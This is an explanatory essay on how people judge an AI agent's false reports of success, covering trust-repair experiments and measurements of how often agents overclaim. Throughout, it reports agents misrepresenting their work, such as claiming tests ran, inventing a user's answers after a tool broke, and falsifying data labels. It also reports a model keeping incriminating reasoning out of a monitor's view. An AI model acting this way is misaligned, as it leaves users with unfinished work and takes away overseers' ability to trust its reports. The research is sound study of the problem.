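A false denial damages trust only if people are convinced it is false. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) gave 282 university students in Sweden newspaper articles about a fictional energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. In the weak-evidence version, the allegations were unproven and the supposed recipients denied them. In the strong-evidence version, hidden-camera footage showed an official taking a bribe from one of the company's executives. The company then either admitted the bribery and apologized or firmly denied it.

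Contrary to what Fuoli and colleagues expected, the apology did not work better than the denial when the evidence was strong. With the footage, students rated the company's integrity at 3.16 out of 7 after a denial and 2.43 after an apology. Their willingness to trust the company did not differ significantly between the two responses. With weak evidence, the denial was better on every measure.

This seems to conflict with the drop in willingness to hire the accountant after a false denial, but the students in Sweden had less reason to be certain that the denial they read was false. They rated the strength of the evidence at only 4.84 out of 7, while the accountant's judges had an official ruling. Fuoli and colleagues suggest that the denial therefore remained somewhat credible. They add that Swedes have unusually high trust in other people and in the courts, which may have made the students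 more lenient. The study measured only first reactions, so it doesn't show what would happen if the company later lost in court.

How easily a user can disprove an agent's claim depends on what the agent said it did. If it said it edited a file, comparing the old and new versions can prove that the file never changed. A claim that it "carefully reviewed" a long document is much harder to disprove, and a user who only suspects that it didn't may give it the benefit of the doubt.

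### Trust after a broken promise

The people who judged the accountant rated a stranger once and had nothing at stake. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied trust over several rounds of a game played for money. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The main measure of trust was whether participants passed the money, which closely matched how much they said they trusted the partner.

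The 262 participants thought they were playing with another person, but the researchers had fixed the partner's choices. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Participants learned the partner's choice even when they kept their money, so everyone saw the same behavior. Half the participants also received false promises. Before the first round, the partner offered to return $12, and before the second wrote, "I'll really return $12 this time."

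The false promises at first made participants an estimated 35 percentage points more likely to pass the money in round 2. By round 3, after the partner had twice returned nothing, participants trusted the partner equally little whether or not they had received the promises. The lies lowered trust only once the partner began to behave well. Among participants who received no further messages, those the partner had deceived were 30 points less likely to pass the money in round 5 and 36 points less likely in round 6. After the last round, they rated the partner 2.21 on a seven-point trust scale, compared with 3.48 for those who had seen the same behavior without the lies.

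Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust recovers after untrustworthy acts alone, but never fully after the same acts combined with deception. Their evidence is better for slower recovery than for permanent damage. Participants saw only five fair rounds, and the researchers estimated a permanent gap of 37 points by extending a curve fitted to participants' choices. The comparison also rests mainly on two groups of about 30 people each.

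The lies also made a later promise less effective. Before round 3, some participants received a new promise that the partner would return $9 every time. If the partner had not lied before, this promise raised the chance of passing the money in that round by 58 percentage points. After two false promises, it raised the chance by only about 7. An apology without a promise had no significant effect in either case. In the long run, fair behavior restored as much trust without a promise as with one. If users respond to agents the same way, an agent that has just overclaimed will gain little by assuring users that its next report is accurate, because they will want to see the work.

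A partner who keeps all $18 is being selfish whether or not they promised otherwise, so the game does not compare a lie with an honest mistake. The lies were also about what the partner would do next, which makes them closer to an agent's promise to run the tests before finishing than to a false report that it has already run them. The false promises also persuaded more people to pass their money in round 2, so more people lost it, and some of the lasting distrust may come from that loss rather than from the lie.

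### Lies that help the listener

Not every lie reduces trust. In *Prosocial lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) note that earlier trust experiments had mostly studied selfish lies, so the results might reflect a dislike of selfishness rather than of lying. To separate lying from selfishness, they used a game in which one player, the sender, tells another how a coin landed. In some versions, a truthful message earned the sender $2 and the other player nothing, while a lie earned the sender $1.75 and the other player $1.

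In the first study, 121 participants received one of these messages, learned how the payoffs worked and then decided whether to trust the sender with money. Of those who heard a lie that benefited them, 56% trusted the sender, compared with 32% of those who heard the selfish truth. They knew the sender had deceived them but also thought the sender was kinder. The result was similar when participants only watched the sender lie to help someone else, so gratitude alone doesn't explain it.

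Levine and Schweitzer then varied honesty and selfishness independently. Among 312 participants, 47% trusted a generous sender and 25% trusted a selfish one, and whether the sender had lied made almost no difference to their choices. But in another study with 974 participants, selfish liars got lower trust ratings than selfish people who told the truth (1.73 against 2.18 out of 7).

All of these studies measured whether people expected the sender to treat them fairly. An agent's user usually has to decide something else: whether to believe a report or check it. For their last study, Levine and Schweitzer designed a game about that choice. One player reports whether the amount of money in a jar is odd or even, and can gain from a successful lie. The other player can either rely on the report, which pays $1.50 if it is true and nothing if it is false, or verify it and receive $1 either way.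 Relying therefore pays more on average only if the report is more than two-thirds likely to be true.

Before choosing, participants saw how their partner had behaved in four earlier rounds of the coin game. Among those whose partner had always told the truth, even when it hurt someone, 57% relied on the report, compared with 37% of those whose partner had told four well-meant lies. The 37% was not significantly different from the 31% who relied on a stranger in a pilot study. But when other participants decided whether to trust the same players with money, 57% trusted the well-meaning liar and 40% trusted the truthful player.

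An agent that falsely says a task is done leaves the user with unfinished work, so the claim would rarely count as a well-meant lie. An agent might exaggerate its progress to spare a user bad news, and the user might think this considerate. But someone who knows that an agent does this has good reason to check its next report.

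## Whether users treat a machine's false success report as a lie

The students who judged the accountant could assume that she knew whether she was telling the truth, but an AI agent's user can't assume the same of the agent. A user who discovers that an agent updated only 14 of the 15 files it claimed to have updated might feel lied to, or might dismiss the false report as a bug.

For the discovered overclaim to count as an integrity violation, the user has to accept four premises:

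1. The report was false.
2. The agent knew it was false, or should have known.
3. Machines ought to be honest.
4. A machine's dishonesty counts as heavily as a person's.

An accurate admission of failure contains no false statement, so on this argument it reflects only on the agent's competence.

### Was the report false?

A success report is easy to call false when the agent never touched the file, but many reports are harder to classify. In the Reddit example of a new function that nothing called, a report saying only that the agent had "added the function" would have been true, even though the change was useless. Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even if every disclosed fact is true.

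Users may also blame themselves. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts about invented chats in which an AI behaved badly. Participants often blamed the person in the chat, and the more experienced users frequently blamed poor prompting. A user who thinks their own instructions were unclear will see a false report as a misunderstanding.

Falsity also matters less to the ordinary idea of lying than the speaker's belief and intent. In a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. In 1981 Coleman and Kay tested all eight combinations of these features. As Kneer (2021) explains in *Can a Robot Lie?*, the speaker's belief was the best predictor of whether people called a statement a lie, and falsity was the worst. When a speaker tried to deceive someone but happened to say something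 true, 70% of participants still called it lying. A user who proves that a machine's report was false therefore still hasn't established the two features that matter more, belief that the report was false and intent to deceive.

### Did the agent know?

On the traditional definition, a liar says something she believes is false and intends the listener to believe it. Many people would say that a program has no beliefs or intentions, so its false report can only be a malfunction, like a fuel gauge stuck on full. If they are right, users who feel lied to have misunderstood what the program is.

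Deception can be defined by behavior. *AI Deception* (2023) calls an AI system deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs to promote some outcome other than the truth. *Truthful AI* (2021) suggests counting a falsehood as a lie if the statement would have changed with what benefited the speaker but hardly at all with the facts.

Suppose two agents each report on 100 test runs, half of which passed. One misreads a tenth of the logs at random, so it reports five failures as passes and five passes as failures. The other reports a pass every time. The careless agent's reports mostly match the results, and its mistakes don't favor either answer. The other agent's reports don't depend on the results, but they get its work accepted. If its training rewarded accepted work, its 50 false reports would arguably meet both definitions, whatever is going on inside it. A fuel gauge stuck on full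 would not meet them, because nothing that a "full" reading achieves caused it to stick.

A user who has seen only one false report can't apply this test, so their reaction will depend on what they believe about the agent. Kneer studied those beliefs with a story about a hotel receptionist called Ken, who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. Ken thinks that the manager is in her office and doesn't want visitors, so he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. Each of the 333 people in the final US sample read one version. When the manager was in her office, 92% said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot, and participants blamed the robot about as much as the human. In another version, the manager had left without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was accidentally true. Even then, 64% said the robot had lied and 75% said the human had, a difference that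 was not statistically significant.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared judgments of AI systems, people and corporations. According to Kneer, participants attributed knowledge to the AI about as readily as to people and corporations. When offered the weaker option of "knowledge" in quotation marks, most rejected it.

But Kneer's story tells readers what the robot thinks, and an agent's users aren't told what it thinks. When Banks didn't tell participants what the AI was thinking, they mostly saw error. In one of the invented chats, an AI helped someone plan a trip to Hawaii and described a hotel inside a volcano, rainbow-colored sand and flying dogs. Only 15 of the 28 participants called this plainly bad behavior. Banks counted 19 mentions of hallucination or unintentional error and 7 of lying or misleading.

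Rogers, Webber and Howard's *Lying About Lying* (2023) suggests that people assume a robot's false statement is a system error unless the robot tells them otherwise. Participants in a simulated emergency drove to a hospital with a robot assistant, which falsely warned them of police on the road. When they later asked about the warning, some heard a plain apology and others heard an apology that admitted the deception. None of the apologies fully restored trust, but the plain one worked best, likely because participants who heard it took the false warning for an error.

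An agent's false report on its own work may be harder to excuse than an imaginary hotel. The agent usually has a record of the commands it ran, so a user can reasonably say that it should have known. A confident tone makes the error more offensive. One of Banks's participants, who got incomplete instructions from an AI for jump-starting a car, complained that it "sounded really confident". A report that the tests passed similarly implies that the agent looked at the results.

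Researchers can sometimes establish what an agent knew. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) counts lies only in rounds where the agent has passed a check on its knowledge. Across 18 models dealing with simulated customers, the agents lied in about a quarter of these rounds without being told to, and in about 69% when told to. Some false statements by agents are therefore not simple mistakes, but ordinary users have no such check and must use the report and the log to guess what the agent knew.

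### Does a machine owe anyone honesty?

Someone who sees an agent as a tool may expect it to work well without expecting it to be sincere. On this view, any duty of honesty belongs to the people who made the agent. One of Banks's participants called an AI untruthful and then said the problem was with the programmer.

Users who blame the programmer still see an integrity violation, but they attribute it to someone other than the machine. A user who thinks a company trained its agent to claim success has reason to distrust the company, and perhaps its other products. Kneer worries that people who instead blame a robot for lying will be too lenient with the humans who used it to deceive.

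People also don't demand complete honesty from robots. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study in which 498 people each read about a robot that either lied, hid an ability or internal state, or appeared to have one it lacked. Participants disapproved most strongly of the robot that hid something. They were willing to accept some lies, which QUT compares with the lies people tell to protect someone from harm. A false success report only spares the user bad news, and it hides what the agent did.

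Users seem to care about an AI's motives. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked with an AI that had a hidden incentive, and some of them received warnings about its manipulative tactics. The warnings affected people's belief that the AI was acting in good faith more than any other measure of trust. Everyone learned about the incentive at the end, but those who had received warnings still rated the AI's advice lower than the others did. Trust in AI in general fell in both groups. These results don't quite prove that people hold AI to a norm of honesty, because advice from a biased source is also likely to be worse, so someone who cared only about quality would have reason to rate it lower too.

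### Do people judge it as they would a person's?

People blamed Ken the human and Ken the robot equally, which suggests that users do treat a machine's false success report as a lie. But Kneer notes that other studies have found double standards. For example, people think it is more wrong for a human to sacrifice one person to save four than for a robot to do so.

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) gave participants a partner in a simulated military mission, either a virtual human or a robot, that led the way and warned of danger. After the pair ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Participants' view of the partner's ability recovered after either explanation, but their view of its benevolence and integrity recovered only when it blamed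 an error. Kox and colleagues found no differences between the human and the robot.

The partner in that study didn't lie about the hazard, so the result is about choices, not false reports. But it weakens the claim that an admitted failure reflects only on competence. An honest admission can reveal an integrity violation if the failure came from a decision against the user's interests. If an agent reports, "I skipped the tests to finish sooner," its user may think worse of its principles even though the report is honest.

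A less humanlike machine produced a similar result. Quinn (2018), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, had students play a ride-share driver who chose customers with the help of an automated system called TED. TED failed on one trial in five. Sometimes it failed through lack of skill, for example by not detecting a traffic jam, and sometimes it gave the customer to another driver because that suited the company. It apologized to one group of students and denied responsibility to the other. Quinn analyzed trust ratings from 65 students, on a scale from 0 to 100:

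| TED's response | Trust after failures of skill | Trust after TED put the company first |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| Denial | 66.8 | 71.2 |

Only the difference after apologies was statistically significant. Quinn argues that this is because, by apologizing for favoring the company, TED admits that it did so on purpose and will probably do it again. It is less clear that the students saw this as a flaw in TED's character. Their average ratings of its integrity were almost the same after both kinds of failure (4.33 and 4.28 out of 7), though only 20 students gave these ratings. The students may just have learned that TED had other priorities.

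Some experiments measure *moral trust* (in qualities such as honesty) separately from *performance trust* (in how well a machine does its job). In Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a Utrecht University study, people played collaborative games in a laboratory with a humanoid robot called Pepper. The robot either played badly or cheated, according to Melot Chesnel's 2024 thesis on the experiment. Cheating reduced moral trust more than bad play did, but reduced performance trust less. After either kind of failure, participants felt more discomfort when the robot denied what it had done than when it apologized or offered compensation. An online experiment, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), also found that moral violations did more damage than performance failures to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again.

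People can distinguish a robot's character from its skill when the robot cheats at a game, but the distinction is less clear for everyday technical failures. Zhang (2021) collected 743 observations online about logic, semantic and syntax failures in robots, and found that people's division between competence and integrity was not clear-cut. A false work report could be seen as a failure of either one, since it might come from a motive like cheating or from an ordinary fault.

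If people judge a machine like a person because they see a mind in it, people who see more of a mind in it should react differently to what it says after a failure. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested this with 400 people in an online warehouse simulation. Participants first rated how capable their robot was of having feelings and acting on intentions. The robot then fetched ten boxes while they checked the serial numbers. In four groups, it picked the wrong box three times and, depending on the group, apologized, promised to do better, claimed that it had picked the correct box, or said nothing. In a fifth group, it made no errors.

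Apologies and denials both worked better among people who credited the robot with more capacity for feeling. The researchers suggest that these people found the robot more sincere. How far people credited it with intentions made no detectable difference. These results fit poorly with the idea that people find a machine's false statements more offensive when they see a mind in it, because the denial was false and participants had the serial numbers to prove it. But the robot's original failure was a simple mistake, and the researchers measured changes in trust, not whether anyone thought the robot had lied. They also did not assign people to see more or less of a mind in the robot, so other differences between participants may explain the results. The benefit of apologizing also varies widely between experiments. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes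 a meta-analysis of 22 studies, which found that apologies do not always work.

### A robot that broke its promise

*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) repeated the accountant experiment's comparison of apology and denial with a robot that people met in person. In the study, 82 people aged 18 to 32 played a tablet game against Echo, a small humanoid robot. Players shot asteroids for points over ten one-minute rounds. In some rounds, a player received a power-up to either score points for every asteroid on the screen or freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Echo promised before round 3 not to freeze the participant, but froze them during that round anyway.

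After the robot, Echo, immobilized a participant, it presented this either as a mistake ("Oh no! I hit the wrong button!") or as deliberate ("Yes! You're immobilized!"). After the round, it either apologized or denied pushing the button. Participants got their first power-up in round 4, and many of those who used it to freeze Echo said they wanted to retaliate. Freezing Echo earned an average of 58 points, compared with 90 for the asteroids.

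| How Echo presented the breach | Echo's response afterward | Participants who froze Echo in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| As a mistake | Apology | 14% (3 of 21) |
| As a mistake | Denial | 29% (6 of 21) |
| As deliberate | Apology | 30% (6 of 20) |
| As deliberate | Denial | 60% (12 of 20) |

Retaliation was clearly more common after a deliberate breach with a denial than after either version of the mistake. The difference between 60% and 30% narrowly missed statistical significance, and the other three groups did not differ significantly from one another.

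The effect of how Echo presented the breach soon faded. In round 4, 45% of participants who had seen a deliberate breach retaliated, compared with 21% of those who had seen a mistake. When they received power-ups again in rounds 6 and 9, the two groups no longer differed significantly. In round 8, Echo used a power-up on the asteroids and left the participant alone, which may have contributed to the round 9 result but can't explain the one in round 6.

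After the game, participants rated their trust in Echo on a seven-point scale. Trust averaged 3.54 after a mistake and an apology, 2.73 after a mistake and a denial, and 2.88 after a deliberate breach and an apology. Participants who saw a deliberate breach and a denial had retaliated most, but they trusted Echo slightly more than those who saw a deliberate breach and an apology, though the difference was not significant. Sebo and colleagues suggest that the retaliation was an immediate reaction, whereas people had time to reflect when answering the questionnaire.

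Most participants agreed that Echo had lied to them, and the average rating was 5.56 out of 7. Agreement was strongest, at 6.50, when Echo apologized for a deliberate breach, and only 5.05 when it denied one. In the apology, Echo admitted the breach by saying, "I promised I wouldn't, and I did." Yet only half as many participants retaliated after the apology as after the denial, so people can apparently be more certain that a robot lied and still be less inclined to punish it.

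Some participants also took promises to the robot seriously. Of the 20 who said they had promised not to freeze Echo, 90% never did, even though Echo had broken its own promise. About 52% of the other participants never froze it. The promise-keepers may just have been more trusting, since they also rated Echo as more trustworthy.

The breach in this study was a broken promise in a competitive game, not a false report on finished work. The closest comparison to an agent's report is between the two groups that saw a mistake. One heard Echo admit to pushing the wrong button, and the other heard it deny pushing the button at all. The denial led to significantly lower trust. But Echo had admitted the mistake out loud moments before denying it, whereas an agent's first report may be all its user has to go on. Sebo and colleagues also had no human opponent for comparison, so their results don't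 show whether people would have judged a person more harshly.

### Three hard cases

Here is how the four premises apply to three false reports that all tests passed:

| What happened | Was the report false? | Did the agent know, or should it have known? | Did it break a norm of honesty? | Would people judge it like a person's lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the tests but misread the log | Yes | It should have known | Probably not | No, more like a colleague's mistake |
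| The agent never ran the tests | Yes, at least about its own work | Probably | Yes, if it knew | Probably |
| The agent never ran the tests and confessed when caught | Yes | Probably, but the confession adds little proof | Yes, if it knew | Probably, though with less wish to punish |

An agent that falsely reports success because it misread a log has been careless. It had the right information, so a user can fairly say that it should have known, but a careless statement is not a lie under the traditional definition. If people treat this agent like the error-prone partner in Kox and colleagues' study, explaining the misreading should restore much of their trust. That excuse is weaker if the agent often mistakes failures for passes but never mistakes passes for failures, because it is then behaving less like the careless agent in the earlier example and more like the one that reports a pass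 every time.

If an agent's log contains no test command, its claim that it ran the tests is false even if the code works, and it can't say that it misread the results. Its best excuse is that it lost track during a long job, or mistook a plan to run the tests for having run them. Users may not find this convincing, because an agent with access to its own log could have checked. They may call the report a lie even if the tests would have passed, as most of Kneer's participants did when the robot's statement was accidentally true. They may also call it a lie without believing that the agent meant to deceive them. When Ken's statement was false, about 10% more people said he had lied than said he intended to deceive. Kneer mentions a possible explanation, that some people saw an "indifferent lie", told without caring whether the listener was deceived.

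An agent that confesses only when caught is the hardest to judge. If a user asks, "You never ran these tests, did you?" and the agent agrees and apologizes, the user may take this as proof that it knew its report was false. But the agent may have checked its log only after the question, or may be agreeing because the user seems to expect it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* warns that sycophantic behavior can reinforce agreement at the expense of useful correction. The log is therefore better evidence than the confession, and a neutral question such as "Which tests did you run?" is better than an accusation.

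The confession probably won't save the agent's reputation for honesty. Echo's apology for a deliberate breach made people more certain that it had lied, and Rogers and colleagues' robot recovered less trust when it admitted the deception. A further denial could be worse. People retaliated most when Echo denied a deliberate breach, and Kim and colleagues' students were less willing to hire the accountant after a false denial than after a confession. A confession at this stage also doesn't raise the agent's candor rate, because the user had already found the failure.

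## How often AI agents claim false success and how often users notice

Users can only call a false success report a lie, or dismiss it as a bug, if they discover it was false. So the trust an AI agent loses through false reports depends on how often it makes them and how often users notice. Researchers have recently used several methods to measure how often agents falsely report success, but they know much less about how often users notice, because users don't complain about the false reports they miss.

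### Real coding sessions

In 2026, researchers examined 8,600 transcripts of real work with coding agents, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from their own internal use. They looked for overselling, which they defined as telling users something that would lead a reasonable person to think the work was materially better, more complete or more verified than the transcript showed. An agent oversells if it claims certainty it doesn't have, leaves errors out of its summary or reports work it never did. It doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, but it must have been able to say something accurate easily, such as "I did not run the tests".

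A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each transcript. It listed the agent's claims, compared each one with the commands and outputs in the transcript, and excluded any claim if the agent had disclosed the discrepancy in the same message. A vague hedge did not count as disclosure, and a false claim still counted if the agent corrected it later. The judge rated a case as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live. A second model then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it.

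In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a product's design, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices, saved them in a file of decisions for other agents to follow, and presented a summary. The user, who had never seen a question, asked where the answers had come from. In a milder case, an agent made a claim that the user could check at a glance. It listed a new link on a dashboard as "verified working", although it could not get past the page's login.

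The researchers found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. At that rate, someone who ran five sessions a day would encounter a severe case about once every 11 working days. Overselling is probably more common overall, because the figure excludes milder cases and the researchers counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it. They also found omissions hard to catch, since the judge had to search the whole transcript for something that wasn't there. But both judges were language models, and the researchers checked only some of their verdicts by hand.

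### What agents report when they fail

The 1.8% is a share of all sessions, so it is not enough to work out how often agents are candid about failing. That would also require a count of the sessions in which they failed. In 1,000 sessions, 1.8% would be 18 severely misleading cases. Those would make up 2% of the failed sessions if agents had failed in 900, but 60% if they had failed in only 30.

One developer did so on a small scale with a browser agent, which clicks and types on web pages. The developer ran it 160 times, using two models on four tasks, with 20 runs of each combination. After each run, a program compared the page with a fixed test of success that the agent had never seen. Here is how many of each 20 runs failed while the agent reported success:

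| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 | 0 |
| Count elements | 18 | 20 |
| Use dynamic controls | 20 | 19 |
| Delete items until one is left | 12 | 2 |

In another five runs, all on the deletion task with Mistral Small, the agent reached its step limit without reporting anything. The agent's candor rate was zero because it never reported a failure. It succeeded in 64 runs and falsely claimed success in 91, so only 41% of its success reports were true.

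These numbers don't describe agents in general, because the developer worked alone on four short tasks and both models are far less capable than the best current ones. The results also depended heavily on the task. Mistral Small did slightly better than gpt-oss-120b at counting but made six times as many false reports about deletion. The rate could vary widely even on a single task. In an earlier series with a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, the agent falsely reported a successful login in 38% of 89 runs, but the rate ranged from 10% to 60% across sessions with the same code and prompt.

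The agent reported obvious failures much more often. When the developer deliberately broke the login session halfway through the task, returning the agent to the login page, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. Llama's failures were less obvious. It would log in successfully, click the "Logout" link and then report, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." A careful reader could spot the mistake, because a login link usually means that nobody is logged in, but a user skimming the report would probably see only the words "successful login".

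Low candor does not seem confined to this one experiment, since Smyth and colleagues found that most of the incomplete jobs they examined came with misleading reports. Their finding is compatible with the 1.8% from ordinary coding sessions. Agents may mislead users about many of their failures and still seldom oversell severely, if most sessions go well or most of the misleading reports are mild.

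### What the developers report

AI companies publish some figures in system cards, the safety and behavior reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks that OpenAI selected to elicit dishonesty. OpenAI counted final responses that misrepresented what the model had done or verified, what tools it had, or whether it was still working in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol gave such responses four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the models had a task that would normally require a search tool, but the tool was unavailable. Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

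These comparisons suggest that newer models can be considerably more candid, but they don't show how often users receive false reports. OpenAI warns that the rates on its coding tasks won't match those in real use, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions its products include to discourage this kind of deception.

OpenAI also ran a simulation closer to ordinary work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model continue from the same point in the conversation. A monitor flagged low-severity misbehavior in 13.62% of the tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. OpenAI lists overclaiming success as one example of such misbehavior, but the category includes many others, so neither figure shows how often the models overclaimed.

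Part of the improvement may also be because Astra's misbehavior was harder for the monitor to detect. The monitor judged the models largely by reading their reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Astra also showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had far fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol, so this suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

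Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. It considers another model, Mythos 5.1, less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and says Mythos 5.1 more often complies when an operator instructs it to assert things it knows are false. Both problems could produce false success reports, but neither finding includes a rate for them.

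### Errands for consumers

Most of this evidence comes from programming, where users can often run the code to check that it works. People also use agents to shop, book appointments and send email. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on such errands in a simulated world of businesses and people. Eight tasks tempted the assistant to make a false or unsourced claim, such as reporting an order it had never placed.

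Three general-purpose models with only basic instructions made such claims in 16 of 67 runs, or 24%. OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, did so in 4 of 23 runs. Fo, an assistant made by the researchers' own company, made none in 20 runs, though they calculate that this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The category also includes invented facts and facts about the wrong person, so the share of false success reports would be lower. Because the tasks were traps, these rates don't show how often an ordinary task would end in a false claim.

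False reports about errands may also take longer to discover. A programmer can open a file as soon as the agent claims to have changed it, but someone whose assistant falsely claims to have placed an order may have no reason to doubt it until the delivery doesn't arrive.

### What users report

Mittal and colleagues looked for users' descriptions of failures in 163,487 Reddit posts, dated from January 2025 to June 2026, from eight forums about AI agents, many of them focused on coding. A language model found 6,623 such descriptions in 4,367 of the posts and sorted them into 23 categories. When the researchers compared a sample with human judgments, the model's labels were right about 95% of the time, but it missed about a third of the failures.

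Mittal and colleagues call a false account of what the agent did *execution misrepresentation*. It accounted for 679 of the descriptions (10.3%), making it the fourth most common category. The top three were running without making progress (15.4%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the expected plan (11.5%). They put false claims about tools, files and sources in separate categories. Together, the four kinds of misrepresentation accounted for 17.3% of the descriptions.

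The 10.3% is a share of complaints, not of agents' reports. People tend to post about failures that surprise or annoy them, and they can't post about an overclaim they never discovered. To learn how common each failure was, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced agent users in July and August 2026. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had essentially no relation to how many of these users had experienced it (ρ = 0.03, where 0 means no relation between two rankings and 1 or −1 means a perfect one).

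Users' memories are also unreliable. When the researchers first asked participants to recall something that had gone wrong, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the study covered. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 81% of those who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. Counts based on complaints or recollections therefore miss some of the overclaims users discovered, along with all the undiscovered ones.

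### Serious failures that are hard to notice

Each survey participant rated five kinds of failure, each illustrated by a short scenario, on how serious they were and how easy they were to notice. A language model wrote one of the scenarios for execution misrepresentation from Reddit posts. In it, an agent reports that it has created one file and updated three others, but the user finds the new file empty and the other three unchanged. The agent insists that it made the edits, so the user redoes the work by hand and rechecks every other success message from that session, as the counting model described earlier implies they should.

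Across the 23 categories, participants tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice (ρ = −0.61). Mittal and colleagues place execution misrepresentation among the failures that are both serious and hard to notice. A hidden failure can do more damage because nobody stops it, so participants may have rated some failures as serious partly because they were hard to notice. These ratings are opinions, and the researchers did not test how many false reports participants would actually catch.

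Participants gave stopping before the task was complete an average seriousness rating of 2.35 out of 5, significantly lower than the other categories. This is weak evidence that users readily forgive an agent that stops and admits that work remains, because in one of the category's three scenarios the agent falsely announces that it has finished moving a website to a mobile app, and the user finds that core features are missing. Participants also saw the category's name and description, which may have drawn their attention to the unfinished work instead of the false announcement.

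When participants described what they would do differently after each failure, they most often proposed changing the agent's instructions (36% of the longer-term changes overall). They tended to suggest restricting the agent's permissions when it had exceeded its authority, and checking its work by hand after misrepresentation. Telling an agent to be honest doesn't help much if the user can't tell from its reports whether it has complied.

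### Why experienced users seem more forgiving

Of the 365 ratings in the survey, 187 came from participants who had experienced the failure themselves. On the five-point scales, they rated it about 0.6 points less serious than people who had not experienced it but thought it could happen to them. They were also almost 0.9 points more willing to delegate similar tasks again. Mittal and colleagues compare this to research on risky choices, in which people give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience.

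Experience may make people more tolerant of failures, perhaps because they learn how to deal with them, but selection could also explain this result. Participants were all still using agents often, so anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure was unlikely to take part. Participants could also report only the failures they had noticed. If they tended to catch these early, before much harm was done, the reported failures would seem less serious than failures in general.

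The two groups also answered different questions. People who had experienced such a failure rated their most recent case, while the others imagined how serious one would be. Someone whose agent once falsely reported making a small edit might rate that as mild, while someone without that experience might picture a false report about a company's customer database. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same users before and after they discover an overclaim, including those who then stop using the agent.

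### What happens when overclaims stay hidden

None of these studies measured what share of overclaims users discover, but a simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks, succeeds at 80, admits 10 failures and falsely reports success on the other 10. The user believes every success report that they haven't found to be false. The agent's record then looks like this:

| Overclaims the user discovers | Apparent success rate | Apparent candor rate | Apparent share of false "done" reports |
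|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 50% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 85% | 67% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 88% | 83% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The agent behaves the same way in every row. A user who discovers none of the overclaims sees ten admitted failures and no false reports, and may conclude that the agent is completely honest. Even a user who discovers two overclaims will think the agent admits most of its failures, when it admits only half.

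Users who miss overclaims may also stop checking for them. With the figures in the earlier example, checking is worthwhile if more than 8.3% (1 in 12) of "done" reports are false. For this agent, 11.1% are false, so checking is worthwhile. But a user who notices only half of the overclaims will put the share at 5.6%, and checking will seem not to be worth it. If they stop, they will notice even fewer overclaims, and the agent will seem even more reliable.

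If two equally skilled agents each fail 20 of 100 jobs, one that admits every failure would seem to succeed 80% of the time, while one that conceals half of them could seem to succeed 90% of the time. If users rate each job when they receive the report, the less honest agent may get higher ratings and more trust. A company that used those ratings to choose between the two could easily pick the less honest one. Users may find some of the false claims later as they keep using the work, but they will already have given their ratings.

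Users can't reliably find hidden overclaims by asking the agent. In an Apollo Research test described by OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When the researchers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or did not correct them. The developer who tested the browser agent found the false reports by examining the web page. Mittal and colleagues recommend giving ordinary users similar evidence, such as screenshots or short video replays that come from the surrounding system rather than the agent.

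## How users rate candor before and after they learn the outcome

An agent can gain more in early ratings by hiding its failures if people strongly prefer confident reports and still prefer them after learning the outcome. Most experiments on this question vary how sure a source sounds, not whether it reports success or failure. Few measure satisfaction directly, so the closest measures are ratings of how much people like a source, how credible they find it, and how much they want to use a system again.

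### Confidence as a shortcut

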